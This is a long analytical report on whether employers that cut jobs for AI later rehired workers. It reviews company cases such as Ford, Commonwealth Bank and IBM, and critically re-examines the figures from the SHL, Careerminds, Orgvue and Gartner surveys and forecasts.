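Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and that Ford expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. These two figures almost certainly measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much Ford saved. Farley would surely have mentioned a saving of nearly $4 billion. Ford's goal of cutting $1 billion in costs in 2026 is a separate figure that covers the whole company.

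The specialists could still easily be worth their pay. One 2025 recall of nearly 700,000 crossovers led to an estimated charge of $570 million. If each of the 350 specialists costs Ford $200,000 a year, an assumed figure, together they cost $70 million a year. Preventing one recall of that size would pay for all of them for about eight years.

Ford's recalls have not yet clearly fallen. It had issued a record 90 recalls by July 2025 and was still the most recalled carmaker in America a year later. Rosenholtz wrote that Ford was on pace for fewer recalls in 2026 but that they might affect more vehicles. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and would not say when the number would start to fall. His point is reasonable, because Ford may recall vehicles it designed long before the new engineers arrived, but it also means that recalls can't yet show whether the hiring worked.

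The JD Power ranking covers new vehicles, so it is a better test of recent changes. But a higher ranking can't show which change mattered most, because Ford made many at once. It reorganised its teams, introduced daily problem-solving meetings, extended its vehicle tests to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles, and improved its AI tools.

A Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains", along with the expertise of its teams. Farley gave people more of the credit, telling Bloomberg TV that Ford had AI vision systems but that the improvement was mostly "old-fashioned hard work". Ford has reasons to praise both, since it is still investing in the tools and wants to keep the engineers. Their contributions may also be hard to separate, for example when a veteran engineer trains the software to detect a fault that it then catches in 33 plants.

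Ford's experience supports the argument that institutional knowledge is hard to automate. But Ford does not fit the definition of an AI boomerang, because nobody has shown that it cut these jobs for AI.

### Amazon and Alphabet

On 8 November, Vedomosti listed Ford, Amazon and Alphabet under a headline about businesses bringing back employees replaced by neural networks. The listing does not identify any job that Amazon or Alphabet cut for AI and later refilled, and the evidence does not show that either company reversed an AI layoff.

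Journalists looking for examples of rehiring at about the same time did not name Amazon or Alphabet. Bussewitz's two examples in October were Klarna and Ford, and Hong used the same two in November. In July, CNBC's examples were Ford, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and IBM, according to The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet are among the most closely watched employers in the world, so a documented reversal at either would have been an obvious example, though a quiet one could have escaped notice.

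Alphabet's Google does rehire many former employees, but it wants them back to build AI, and it competes with other laboratories for the same people. CNBC reported in December 2025 that about 20% of the AI software engineers Google had hired that year were "boomerang" employees, meaning they had worked there before. Alphabet may be on the list because a search for "boomerang" and "AI" quickly turns up this report, but that is a guess.

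The only other information on Alphabet is the Washington Times report of workers in "redefined roles" at Google. Without knowing what those roles are, outsiders cannot tell whether these workers do the work their laid-off colleagues did.

Amazon is a weaker example still. It announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, and many commentators linked them to AI because Andy Jassy, its chief executive, had said in June that AI would shrink its corporate workforce. But days after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about company culture and were not really driven by AI, at least for now. If Amazon later refilled some of those jobs, it would have reversed a layoff that, by its own account, it had not made for AI.

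### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, is the clearest case of an employer reversing job cuts it had linked to AI. In July 2025, after introducing a voice bot to answer calls, it told 45 customer service workers that their jobs were redundant. In August it withdrew the redundancies and apologised. The bank said it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business and that the roles were not redundant.

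The bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said calls were rising and that managers were offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank backed down before any ruling.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls a day per worker. Assuming a call-centre worker typically handles 40 a day, the bot would have saved the work of ten people. Unless the 45 had other duties or took unusually long calls, the bank would have been cutting more than four times as many jobs as the bot had replaced, even if the union was wrong about rising calls.

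Later accounts make the bot's failure sound more certain than it was. The American Bazaar, summarising CNBC, says that the system struggled with enquiries and that this led to more calls. That is plausible, because customers who get a useless answer often ring again, but calls to a bank can also rise because of an outage, a fraud scare or a change in interest rates. The bank admitted that it had assessed its staffing needs poorly, which it could have done even if the bot had worked well.

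The bank let the affected workers choose between keeping their current roles, moving to another job at the bank or leaving. This was therefore mostly a dropped plan, though anyone who chose to leave would be an exception. The American Bazaar also says the bank had replaced the workers and then restored staffing levels, which wrongly implies that they all left and came back.

This was better for the workers than a recall would have been, since they did not have to go months without pay or negotiate their way back. It also suggests why documented cases are rare. The public knows about these 45 jobs largely because a union challenged the bank's figures and a tribunal could hear the dispute. An employer without a union could have made the same mistake, called a few people back and never mentioned it, as SHL's Lucy Beaumont says some do.

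### IBM

IBM's new jobs are mostly different from the ones it automated, though it often appears in lists of companies that changed course on AI. Arvind Krishna, its chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. But he said IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings let it hire more programmers and salespeople.

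IBM's supposed reversal is a plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. The American Bazaar reports that AI handled most routine personnel requests at IBM, but that executives still considered people essential for judgement, ethics and complex decisions. This suggests that some personnel staff kept their jobs, but it doesn't show that IBM refilled the jobs it had automated.

Suppose IBM's software answers employees' questions about parental leave, and a woman who used to answer them loses her job. The next year IBM hires three graduates to write software. Its workforce has grown by two, and it may well have decided that cutting junior jobs everywhere would leave it short of experienced staff later. But IBM still doesn't need anyone to answer those questions, and the woman is unlikely to be offered a graduate programming job.

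IBM's plan is therefore evidence against the idea that AI will make large employers stop hiring young people. But it is almost no evidence that AI failed at the work IBM gave it, because IBM says the software did most of that work successfully.

### The cases compared

| Employer | What it cut | What the AI did | What it reversed | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | No known jobs for AI; 7,000 in a 2019 restructuring | Checked assembly by camera and worked from design requirements | Its heavy reliance on automated quality tools; added about 350 specialists | None of the four, on present evidence |
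| Klarna | Posts left empty as staff departed; work done by contractors' agents | Took over most customer service chats | Its focus on cheap service; recruited a few skilled agents | Similar work under different terms |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 customer service jobs, announced in July 2025 | Answered calls with a voice bot | The redundancies, in August 2025 | Dropped plan |
| IBM | Work of a couple of hundred personnel staff | Handled most routine personnel requests | Nothing shown; expanded entry-level hiring | None shown |
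| Amazon | About 14,000 corporate jobs, which Jassy said were not really cut for AI | No replacement of these workers shown | Nothing shown | None shown |
| Alphabet | No specific AI cut identified in the claim | No replacement shown | Nothing shown; Google rehired former AI engineers and added "redefined roles" | None shown; possibly similar work under a new title |

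## The SHL survey of workers asked back

In a survey SHL published in October 2026, almost a fifth of American workers said an employer had replaced them with AI and then called them back. If their answers are accurate, this has happened to millions of people. Yet none of the named employers is on record as having called back a particular worker it had replaced with AI, and reporters have barely documented a single case.

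The research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online for SHL in June and July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, the firm questioned 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom.

| Group | Said AI had replaced them and the employer later asked them back | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| US workers | 19.1% | 197 |
| UK workers | 13% | 131 |
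| Both countries | 16% | 327 |
| Workers aged 18 to 24 | 24% | – |

The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages, so SHL's own counts may differ slightly.

Recalls were a side topic in SHL's report, *Talent Mobility at Work in 2026*, which is mainly about moving staff between jobs within a company. Tilo's *Is HR overlooking eager workers waiting for opportunities?* (2026), published on 15 October, covers these internal moves and reports that 84% of workers wanted their employer to show them suitable internal openings and 89% would take a formal skills assessment. SHL publicised the finding about recalls two weeks later, on 29 October. The company also sells SHL Talent Mobility, a product that compares an employee's skills with those a new role requires, as SHL's *A Smarter Way to Align Talent to Opportunity* explains. SHL had little commercial reason to doubt a striking figure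 suggesting that employers don't know what their staff can do.

News accounts of the survey paraphrase its question instead of quoting it, and their versions differ. SmarterArticles describes people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI" and whose employer then asked them back. Hong, in Fortune, describes people replaced by AI whose employer then asked them to return to their jobs. Canadian HR Reporter says the report defines AI rebounding as replaced employees going back to the same job, which would leave out anyone who turned the offer down. A worker could answer yes to one of these versions and no to another.

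### A fifth of which workers

The headline of Hong's article gives the main finding as nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI", but the text gives it as 19.1% of everyone in the American half of the survey.

The two versions imply very different numbers of workers called by their employers. If the headline is right and 10 out of 1,000 workers lost their jobs to AI, employers later called two of those ten. If the text is right, employers called 191 of the 1,000, so far more than ten must have lost their jobs.

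SmarterArticles reports that 52% of everyone in SHL's survey knew of at least one case of a laid-off worker being asked back, which could be their own, a friend's or one they had only heard about. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 36% said it had happened to someone close to them. People who have never lost a job can give those answers, so SHL seems to have asked everyone the same question.

The combined figure for the two countries also fits this reading. Weighting 19.1% and 13% by the number of people questioned in each country gives 16.1%, and SHL reported 16%. But this match does not rule out the possibility that the percentages cover only replaced workers. If the two countries had about the same number of replaced workers in the survey, the combined figure would also be about 16%.

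It is hard to see, however, where such groups would have come from. If the sample matched the public layoff counts, one or two of the 1,029 Americans would have lost a job to AI, which is too few to produce a figure of 19.1%.

Other outlets repeated the headline's mistake of applying the figure only to workers replaced by AI. InternetUA's *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Hong's article, makes the mistake in its title but gives the correct base further down. Edison's *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*, on the technology site Gadget Review, also reports that 19% of US workers replaced by AI were asked to return. Mathrubhumi's *AI സ്വാധീനം* (2026), from a Malayalam-language Indian newspaper, correctly gives the figure as one in five employees in the United States.

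The mistaken version is much easier to believe, which may be why editors published it. A fifth of the 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs that Goldman Sachs has counted would be about 40,000 people, a plausible number for a new trend. Mathrubhumi reports the survey more accurately, but the resulting claim about the country can hardly be true.

### Thirty million people

According to SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, 5.1% of US wage and salary employment is about 7.9 million jobs. That implies a total of roughly 155 million jobs, not counting the self-employed. If 19.1% of wage and salary workers had been through AI rebounding, that would be almost 30 million people.

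For every AI-attributed layoff in Goldman's count, then, about 140 workers would have lost a job to AI and been asked back. The total number replaced would be even higher unless employers asked everyone back. If they asked back only half, they would have replaced nearly 60 million workers.

SHRM estimates that 7.9 million jobs are at high risk of displacement by automation, based partly on a 2026 survey of 14,245 American workers. SHL's figure would mean that employers had already replaced, and then tried to rehire, almost four times that many people. SHRM could be underestimating the risk, but for SHL's figure to be right, SHRM would have to be badly wrong about something that had already happened to its own members' staff.

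SHL's 19.1% figure also doesn't fit polling on workers' fears. Gallup found that 27% of US workers worry about losing their jobs to technology, a record, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). Someone who has already lost a job to software would presumably worry about it happening again. If all of SHL's 19.1% were worried, only about one in ten of the remaining workers could be, in a year when AI layoffs were constantly in the news. Some people may feel safer after being asked back, but probably not most of them.

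Another oddity in SHL's results is that only 52% of the sample had come across AI rebounding, even though 16% said it had happened to them. If it had really happened to 16% of workers, spread evenly, and a typical person knows the recent job history of ten others, more than 80% of people would know of at least one case. Yet 57% of those who had not been through it themselves said they had not come across it at all. Cases may be concentrated in a few occupations, and people don't always tell their friends that they lost a job to AI, but an experience shared by one worker in six should still be better known.

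Sampling error cannot explain the result. A random sample of 1,029 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, though SmarterArticles says CNBC reported a margin of 5%. Even a true share of 14% would mean about 22 million people.

### How 197 people could have said yes

The layoff counts certainly miss some cases, such as a small firm that lets its bookkeeper go without announcing it, or a large one that describes its layoffs as "simplifying". If the counts caught only one AI layoff in ten, the actual total would be about 2.1 million. If employers called back a third of those people, or 700,000 workers, Propeller would have found about five of them among the 1,029 Americans it surveyed, but it found 197.

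The wording of the question could account for many more. If SHL asked something close to SmarterArticles' paraphrase, a hurried reader could take "laid off or replaced by AI" to mean laid off for any reason, or replaced by AI. Temporary layoffs are common in some industries, and in the spring of 2020 employers sent huge numbers of people home and later called them back. A waiter who was laid off for six weeks in the pandemic and then called back could truthfully answer yes to the question as he understood it.

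Some of those who said yes may never have left the payroll. For example, a retailer might move a copywriter to other work and use AI to write its product descriptions, then ask her to resume writing them after customers complain about wrong measurements. She could reasonably say that AI had replaced her and that her employer had then asked her to return. But her employer never laid her off, so layoff counts would not include her, and she isn't a case of AI rebounding as SHL describes it.

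Such reversals could well be common, because a manager can hand a task to software and take it back within a week, without a redundancy payment or a press release. If a large share of the 197 were describing something like this, SHL has measured how often employers try AI on a task and then return it to a worker. That would be useful to know, but it would be about changes of duties, and the workers would have kept their wages throughout.

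Careless answers are another source of error. Online panels usually give members a small reward for each survey, and some members click through without reading. This can ruin an estimate of something rare, though it does little harm when a survey asks about something common.

Suppose that one worker in 1,000 really has lost a job to AI and been invited back. That is generous, since it would mean that employers had tried to recall about three-quarters of the people in Goldman's count. Call this true share *t*, and let *f* be the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes. If everyone with a real case says yes as well, the share that the survey reports will be *t* + (1 − *t*) × *f*. For every 1,000 workers the results look like this:

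| Wrong "yes" answers among everyone else | Real cases | Mistaken cases | Share the survey reports | Real cases as a share of all "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 5% | 1 | 50 | 5.1% | 2% |
| 19% | 1 | 190 | 19.1% | 0.5% |

If one person in a hundred answered wrongly, the survey would report eleven times the true number, and ten of every eleven yes answers would be wrong. Even a much higher error rate would distort the figure for a common experience far less. If 300 of the 1,000 had recently changed jobs and 5% of the other 700 wrongly said they had, 335 people would say yes, and about 90% of them would be right.

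Carelessness alone is unlikely to have produced the 19.1%, though. If the question offered four answers (it happened to me, to someone close to me, I have heard of it, or none of these), a person clicking at random would choose the first one a quarter of the time. About three-quarters of the Americans would have had to click at random to produce 197 mistaken answers, and Propeller would surely have noticed that. A more ordinary rate of random clicking, perhaps one person in ten, would add about 2.5 percentage points.

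The difference between the two countries also suggests that the answers contain some information, since a six-point gap between samples of this size would very rarely arise by chance. The more natural explanation is that American employers lay off and recall people more freely, or had gone further in trying AI on their employees' tasks, although Americans may have answered more carelessly than Britons.

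The result for the youngest workers is harder to believe. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 24% said that an employer had replaced them with AI and wanted them back, 1.5 times the share in the whole sample. Yet these workers have held jobs for only a few years, so they usually have the least institutional knowledge for an employer to miss. Young people do fill many of the customer service jobs that employers have tried to automate, and those employers may contact former staff because they are already trained, but a fifth to a quarter of a whole age group is too many for that to explain. Young workers whose duties keep changing, or who rush through surveys on their phones, would produce the same pattern.

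Most of the 197 respondents were probably describing something real but milder than AI rebounding, such as a change of duties or an ordinary temporary layoff. Careless answers probably account for much of the rest. A few may well have been true recalls, but the survey can't be used to estimate how many, because a real rate of either one in 1,000 or one in 200 would be too low to distinguish from the mistaken answers.

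### Who got an offer and who went back

A yes answer, even if accurate, means only that a worker was asked back. A claims handler who refused and now works for a competitor counts the same as one who went back to her old job, so SHL's figures cannot show how many people returned. Beaumont's statement that the business "ends up rehiring the same experts" goes beyond what the survey measured.

The survey also covered only people who had a job in the summer of 2026, so it left out workers who had lost theirs to AI and were still looking or had given up. This matters little for the share of all workers who were asked back, because the employed far outnumber the unemployed. But it would matter a great deal in estimating how likely a laid-off worker is to get an offer.

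Suppose an insurer replaces 100 people and later invites 20 of them back. When the survey takes place, all 20 have jobs, some at the insurer and some elsewhere. Of the other 80, half have found new jobs and half are unemployed. A survey of employed people can reach only 60 of the original 100, and 20 of those 60 will say they were asked back. The chance of being asked back would look like one in three, when it was one in five. If SHL ever published the figure in the Fortune headline, the share of replaced workers whom employers asked back, it would probably be too high for this reason alone.

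### What workers say they would want

SHL also asked what it would take for people to return. SmarterArticles reports the figures for Americans alone from CNBC.

| Answer | US and UK | US only |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a substantial pay rise | 51% | – |
| Would want written guarantees of future job security | 42% | – |
| Would want full openness about how AI would be used in the role | 40% | – |
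| Would want an apology or acknowledgement from leadership | – | 30% |
| Would not return under any circumstances | 8% | 6.6% |

The accounts disagree about whose wishes these are. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) attributes them to "those asked to return", Hong to "the returnees", and Canadian HR Reporter to "workers". InternetUA says that people who had agreed to return insisted on these terms. Tilo's *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026) says that AI-replaced employees "would want" more pay before returning, and the title of the SHL release that Hong links to says that replaced workers "would demand" it.

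The survey question must have been at least partly about an imagined offer. 8% answered that they would never go back under any circumstances, which someone who had already gone back couldn't sensibly say. The percentages are therefore best read as what workers would want, not as a record of what returning workers asked for, let alone what they got.

The number of people who answered this question is also uncertain. If SHL asked only the 327 or so who said they had been through AI rebounding, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the difference between wanting guarantees and wanting openness about AI could be due to chance. If everyone in the survey answered, the margin is about 2 points, but most of them would have been guessing how they would feel in a situation they had never faced. The published figures fit either possibility. For example, 6.6% is both 13 of the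 197 Americans who said they had been asked back and 68 of all 1,029 Americans surveyed.

In practice the two may not differ much. If most of the yes answers were mistaken, most of the 327 had never had to weigh such an offer either. Ticking "substantial pay increase" in a survey doesn't commit anyone to anything, and a person with a job can be choosy. The same person might settle for her old salary after four months out of work. The unemployed, whom SHL didn't survey, might be more willing to go back and ask for less.

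Edison says that most of these workers "now demand higher pay and job guarantees". Just over half wanted a substantial pay rise, but only 42% wanted guarantees. The first three conditions alone add up to 133%, so people could choose more than one, but the published figures don't show how many wanted both a pay rise and guarantees.

The 8% refusal rate is the more surprising result. In the Glassdoor poll that Fortune reported in 2023, 58% of professionals said they would never go back to a company that had laid them off. Differences between the questions may explain most of the gap. SHL's respondents could ask for more money, a written promise and an apology, which gave them alternatives to choosing "never". SHL also found that 47% would rather retrain for something different than lose their job if AI significantly changed their role, which suggests that many people care most about staying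 employed.

SmarterArticles interprets the wish for written guarantees as a response to a broken promise. It cites a survey published in 1994 by the organisational psychologists Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau, who questioned 128 management graduates when they were recruited and again two years later. By then, 54.8% said their employer had broken an unwritten obligation to them. Those who did also trusted their employers less and were more inclined to leave. Software had not replaced these graduates, but many of them might also have wanted their employer's promises in writing.

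## What employer surveys, payroll data and forecasts say about how common it is

Published figures for how often employers reverse AI layoffs range from about 5% to 68%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers counted companies that refilled jobs, some counted the refilled jobs, and others counted people who returned to the employer that had laid them off.

Very different percentages can therefore describe the same events. Suppose the ten companies in an insurance group each lay off 100 people in January and give AI as the reason. By December, three of them have found that they cut too deeply, and they refill 50, 30 and 20 posts. They give 30 of these 100 posts to people they had laid off and 70 to new people.

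In a survey of the ten personnel managers, 30% of the companies would report reversing AI layoffs. But only 10% of the posts came back (100 of 1,000), and payroll records would show that only 3% of the workers were rehired. All three figures are correct, but reporting that employers rehired 30% of the workers they replaced with AI would overstate the share tenfold.

### The figures by what they count

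Most of the figures for companies come from firms that sell workforce services. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) surveyed 600 HR professionals in February who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) covers 1,163 senior leaders, mostly at large organisations, in eight countries and territories. Its *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) covers 300 HR managers in the United States, surveyed in September 2025.

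Two sources used employment data instead of managers' survey answers. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* draws on the records of 142 large organisations. The payroll company ADP measured how many new hires had worked for the same employer before, as reported in Business Insider's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*.

The forecasts come from two research firms, Forrester and Gartner. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* includes one about jobs. Gartner has published three, the first about planned cuts (Gartner, 2025) and the second, in February 2026, about companies that had already made cuts (Gartner, 2026). The third is about individual employees. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reported it in September, and Gartner (2026) repeated it in October.

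| Counts | Source | Kind | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Orgvue, September 2025 | Survey | US organisations that cut jobs to save money with AI | 32% had to rehire |
| Companies | Robert Half, US, April 2026 | Survey | Hiring managers whose organisations cut positions because of AI | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Companies | Robert Half, Canada, 2026 | Survey | Hiring managers whose organisations cut positions after adopting AI | 34% reinstated the same or very similar roles |
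| Companies | Careerminds, February 2026 | Survey | Organisations that made AI-led layoffs | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
| Companies | Orgvue, early 2025 | Survey | Leaders who made redundancies because of AI | 55% admitted wrong decisions |
| Companies | Gartner, February 2026 | Forecast | Companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI | 50% will hire for similar work under other titles by 2027 |
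| Companies | Gartner, June 2025 | Forecast | Organisations that expected to cut customer service staff significantly | 50% will drop the plan by 2027 |
| Jobs | Forrester, late 2025 | Forecast | AI-attributed layoffs | Half quietly reversed, offshore or at lower pay |
| People | Visier, 2018–2024 | Records | People laid off for any reason | 5.3% rehired by the same employer |
| People | Gartner, September and October 2026 | Forecast | Employees replaced by AI | 30% rehired by 2029 |
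| People | SHL, summer 2026 | Survey | All employed adults in the US sample | 19.1% said an employer had replaced them and asked them back |
| People | ADP, March 2025 | Records | New hires | 35% had worked for the employer before |

The table has no direct measurement of the share of lost jobs that came back. Its only figure for jobs is a forecast, so any estimate has to come from the surveys of companies.

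### Why the employer surveys disagree

Three of the surveys found that about a third of employers had brought roles back. They used different samples, which makes the figure more believable, but none of the estimates is precise. Orgvue has not published how many of the 300 managers it surveyed worked for organisations that had cut jobs for AI savings. If the share was 39%, as in its earlier international survey, its 32% figure is based on about 117 managers and has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

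Orgvue attributes the rehiring to savings that did not materialise. HRTechEdge, reporting on the same survey, attributes it to technology that could not fully replace the work. These are different problems, since an insurer's software might settle claims well but still cost more, with licences and checking included, than the claims handlers it replaced.

Careerminds' result is about twice as high. Careerminds found that 35.6% of organisations had refilled more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. The other 32% presumably refilled fewer than a quarter, or none. These percentages are based on roughly 450 to 480 of the 600 people who took part, because only "over three in four" said their organisation had laid people off due to technology such as AI. That is still enough people to rule out sampling error as the explanation for such a large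 gap.

A different base could explain the discrepancy between the surveys. *The AI Layoff Boomerang*, a blog post by the software company Rework, gives the same result as a share of "companies that did rehire". If that is correct, the surveys agree quite well, since about a third of employers brought roles back and about a third of those brought back more than half. But Careerminds' own report clearly gives the base as companies that had made AI-led layoffs, so Rework may have misread it.

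If every organisation cut the same number of roles, Careerminds' brackets suggest that roughly 26% to 60% of those roles came back, depending on whether each employer refilled the fewest or the most its bracket allows. Rework reads those percentages as applying only to the third of employers that rehired at all, which would lower the share of all lost roles that came back to between 9% and 20%.

The assumption of equal cuts matters because a survey counts a firm that laid off two bookkeepers and rehired one the same as a firm that laid off thousands. If small employers reverse their cuts more readily than large ones, the true share of job cuts reversed will be lower than any of these estimates.

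Employer surveys also make it hard to tell how often AI causes layoffs in the first place. In Orgvue's 2025 survey, 39% of leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) analysed annual filings and found that AI contributed to fewer than 10% of corporate restructurings. The first figure is a share of leaders and the second is a share of restructurings, so a leader who went through five restructurings, one of them involving AI, would count towards the 39% even though AI played a part in only one of the five. Companies may also be more careful about naming AI in a legal filing than in a questionnaire.

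Careerminds ends its report by recommending its own product for planning such decisions, and the other survey firms also sell services. That is a reason to prefer the lower figures where the surveys conflict.

### Where the six-month figures come from

Articles about the AI boomerang often claim that most rehiring happens within six months. The claim comes from Careerminds, but coverage has linked it to other surveys. Rework gives no source for it and places it two paragraphs after Robert Half's finding, so a reader would naturally credit Robert Half. Rework also applies the figures to individual rehires instead of organisations, and reports the 2.1% of companies that waited more than a year as "fewer than 2%".

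Careerminds reported that 52.1% of personnel leaders said their organisation had rehired for eliminated roles within six months and that "a further 17.8%" had begun within three. If the two groups are separate, as "further" implies, adding them puts the share within six months at about 70%, and the figure usually cited is too low.

The survey could hardly have found slow reversals, though, because it covered people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, and almost none of them could have waited more than a year to rehire. Careerminds asked its questions in February, so an employer that cut a department in January 2026 and refilled it that September would not have appeared as a rehirer. This design would have produced a tiny figure however quickly employers came to regret their cuts, though Careerminds treats the 2.1% as a sign that they regret them quickly.

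Visier's records are better evidence of how soon workers return. The returning workers in its data came back after just under six months on average, and most came back within ten months. Visier followed people for 15 months, according to Business Insider, so most of the returns happened well before the period ended. The data cover all kinds of layoffs, but they suggest that a worker who has heard nothing after a year probably won't be asked back.

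Some accounts also misreport Careerminds' figures for refilled roles as figures for rehired people. PropertyCasualty360 (2026), republishing an article from HR Executive, wrote that about 36% of the organisations "had hired back more than half of the laid-off employees". Careerminds encouraged the mistake by presenting its figures for roles under the heading "Most organizations rehire laid-off employees within 6 months". In the invented insurance group, one company refilled 50 of the 100 posts it had cut. If 15 of those 50 posts went to former staff, the company rehired 15% of the people it had laid off.

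### How many employers regret their AI layoffs

The most repeated figure for employer regret, 55%, is usually attributed to Forrester. The Register's *AI layoffs to backfire* reports that "55 percent of employers regret laying off workers because of AI". ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* applies the figure only to companies that cut staff in favour of automation. Neither article gives a sample size, and Forrester's public summary of its predictions does not mention the figure.

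Forrester's 55% figure for regret probably comes from Orgvue's survey of February and March 2025. In that survey, 39% of leaders said they had made employees redundant because of deploying AI, and 55% of those admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. By 19 May, months before Forrester's report, *‘We Acted Too Quickly’* (Shein, 2025) had already turned this into 55% who "now regret the decision". Forrester's figure matches that version in its percentage, its subject and the word "regret".

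The match does not prove that Orgvue is the source of Forrester's figure, because Forrester runs its own surveys and could have asked about regret itself. In the same report, 57% of people in charge of AI investment expected AI to increase headcount over the next year, while 15% expected a decrease. ITPro treats the Orgvue survey as separate research that supports Forrester's, which would count one survey twice if Orgvue is the source.

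If the "55% of employers" figure comes from Orgvue's survey, it should be 55% of the 39% of leaders who had made redundancies, or about 21% of everyone surveyed. Those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about redundancies, which is milder than regretting the layoffs. A manager who dismissed the wrong three people from a team of ten, for example, may still be glad the team is smaller.

Orgvue's 55% figure is also dated. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) presented it as current in August 2026, when the survey answers would have been about 18 months old. The leaders surveyed were judging even older software.

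Careerminds' finding on regret has also been exaggerated. CPA Practice Advisor reported in its headline that nine in ten personnel leaders regret AI-driven layoffs. In the survey, 41.2% said they would definitely approach such redundancies differently, 50.3% would make selective changes, such as rethinking which roles to cut, and 8.4% would do everything the same way again. The 41.2% is a better measure of regret than the nine in ten, because few managers would say they would do everything the same way again about any large project.

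Regret doesn't show that an employer rehired anyone, either, since it may have no money to undo the layoff.

### What employment records show

Visier found that 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. This is the most reliable figure in the table because Visier took it from records of who left and who returned. A manager answering a survey may not know whether a new colleague in another department had worked for the company before. The 5.3% may include people who returned to different jobs.

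However, most AI-attributed layoffs came too late to affect the figure. The data covers 2018 to 2024, according to Business Insider. By Challenger's count, employers had announced about 17,000 AI-attributed US job cuts by the end of 2024, only 9% of the AI-attributed total through October 2026. Hardly any of the layoffs in the data can therefore have been AI layoffs, despite Axios's headline. Derler, the Visier researcher, told Axios that the rate had been relatively stable since 2018 but had recently risen slightly, and that it was hard to tell why.

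The 5.3% is best used as a baseline for how often people return after an ordinary layoff. Reversed AI layoffs could lead to more recalls than usual, because an employer that discovers it has lost knowledge it needs will want the people who had it. They could also lead to fewer, because some employers will want different skills for the new version of the job and others will send the work abroad.

The workers most exposed to AI also seem less likely than average to be rehired. In Visier's data, managers had a 68% higher rehiring rate than other employees, and high performers a 120% higher rate than everyone else. People with 10 to 15 years of service also returned more often. Entry-level workers usually have neither seniority nor long service, and in Careerminds' survey, the largest group of personnel leaders, 31.5%, said their AI layoffs had hit entry-level roles hardest.

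ADP's figure is much higher because it measures the share of new hires who had worked for the employer before, which rose from 26% in March 2022 to 35% in March 2025. That share normally includes people who had resigned as well as people the employer had laid off. If a company lays off 100 people and later hires 20, seven of whom used to work there, returning workers make up 35% of its new hires. But even if all seven came from the layoff, the company has rehired only 7% of the people it laid off. The share can also rise just because a company hires fewer people who have never worked there, as many employers did in the slow job market of 2025.

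### What the forecasts rest on

Gartner published its February forecast about companies hiring again under new job titles alongside an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders. Only 20% of the leaders had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Most said their headcount had stayed steady while they served more customers.

The survey can be used to estimate how many companies the forecast applies to, but not how many will rehire. The 20% who had cut staff because of AI are about 64 leaders, and Gartner has not published how many of them had started hiring again. If half of them rehire, that will be about 10% of customer service departments. The headline "Half of Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire" is easy to misremember as half of all companies.

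If a third of employers had already refilled roles by the spring of 2026, an increase to half by some point in 2027, as Gartner forecasts, would be unsurprising. The forecast will also be hard to check, because someone will have to decide whether the new hires do similar work. For example, an online shop that cut ten agents and then hired two "customer experience advisers" could count towards it.

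Gartner had made a similar forecast in June 2025, that half of organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027, but it concerned dropped plans rather than rehiring. In a poll of 163 service leaders published with the forecast, 95% planned to keep human agents to help define AI's role. This is weak support for the forecast, because a company planning to cut its agents from 500 to 50 would also be planning to keep human agents.

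The forecast about individual employees is much bolder. In September, Tilo reported the forecast that 30% of employees replaced by AI "will need to be rehired" by 2029, often at a significantly higher cost. In October, Gartner wrote that they "will be rehired", which is a stronger claim because employers often fail to hire people they need. Gartner's headline adds the condition "if Organisations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning", so if far fewer people are rehired, Gartner can credit better planning.

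Gartner has not published a method for the 30%. The October release cites a July survey of 297 heads of personnel, in which only 19% of organisations had planning practices that helped leaders understand how AI was changing work. Poor planning could plausibly lead to bad layoffs, but the survey did not measure rehiring. The forecast would require people replaced by AI to return at nearly six times the rate Visier found for ordinary layoffs. Gartner's wording refers to "employees", and a forecast that employers would refill 30% of the roles would be easier to believe.

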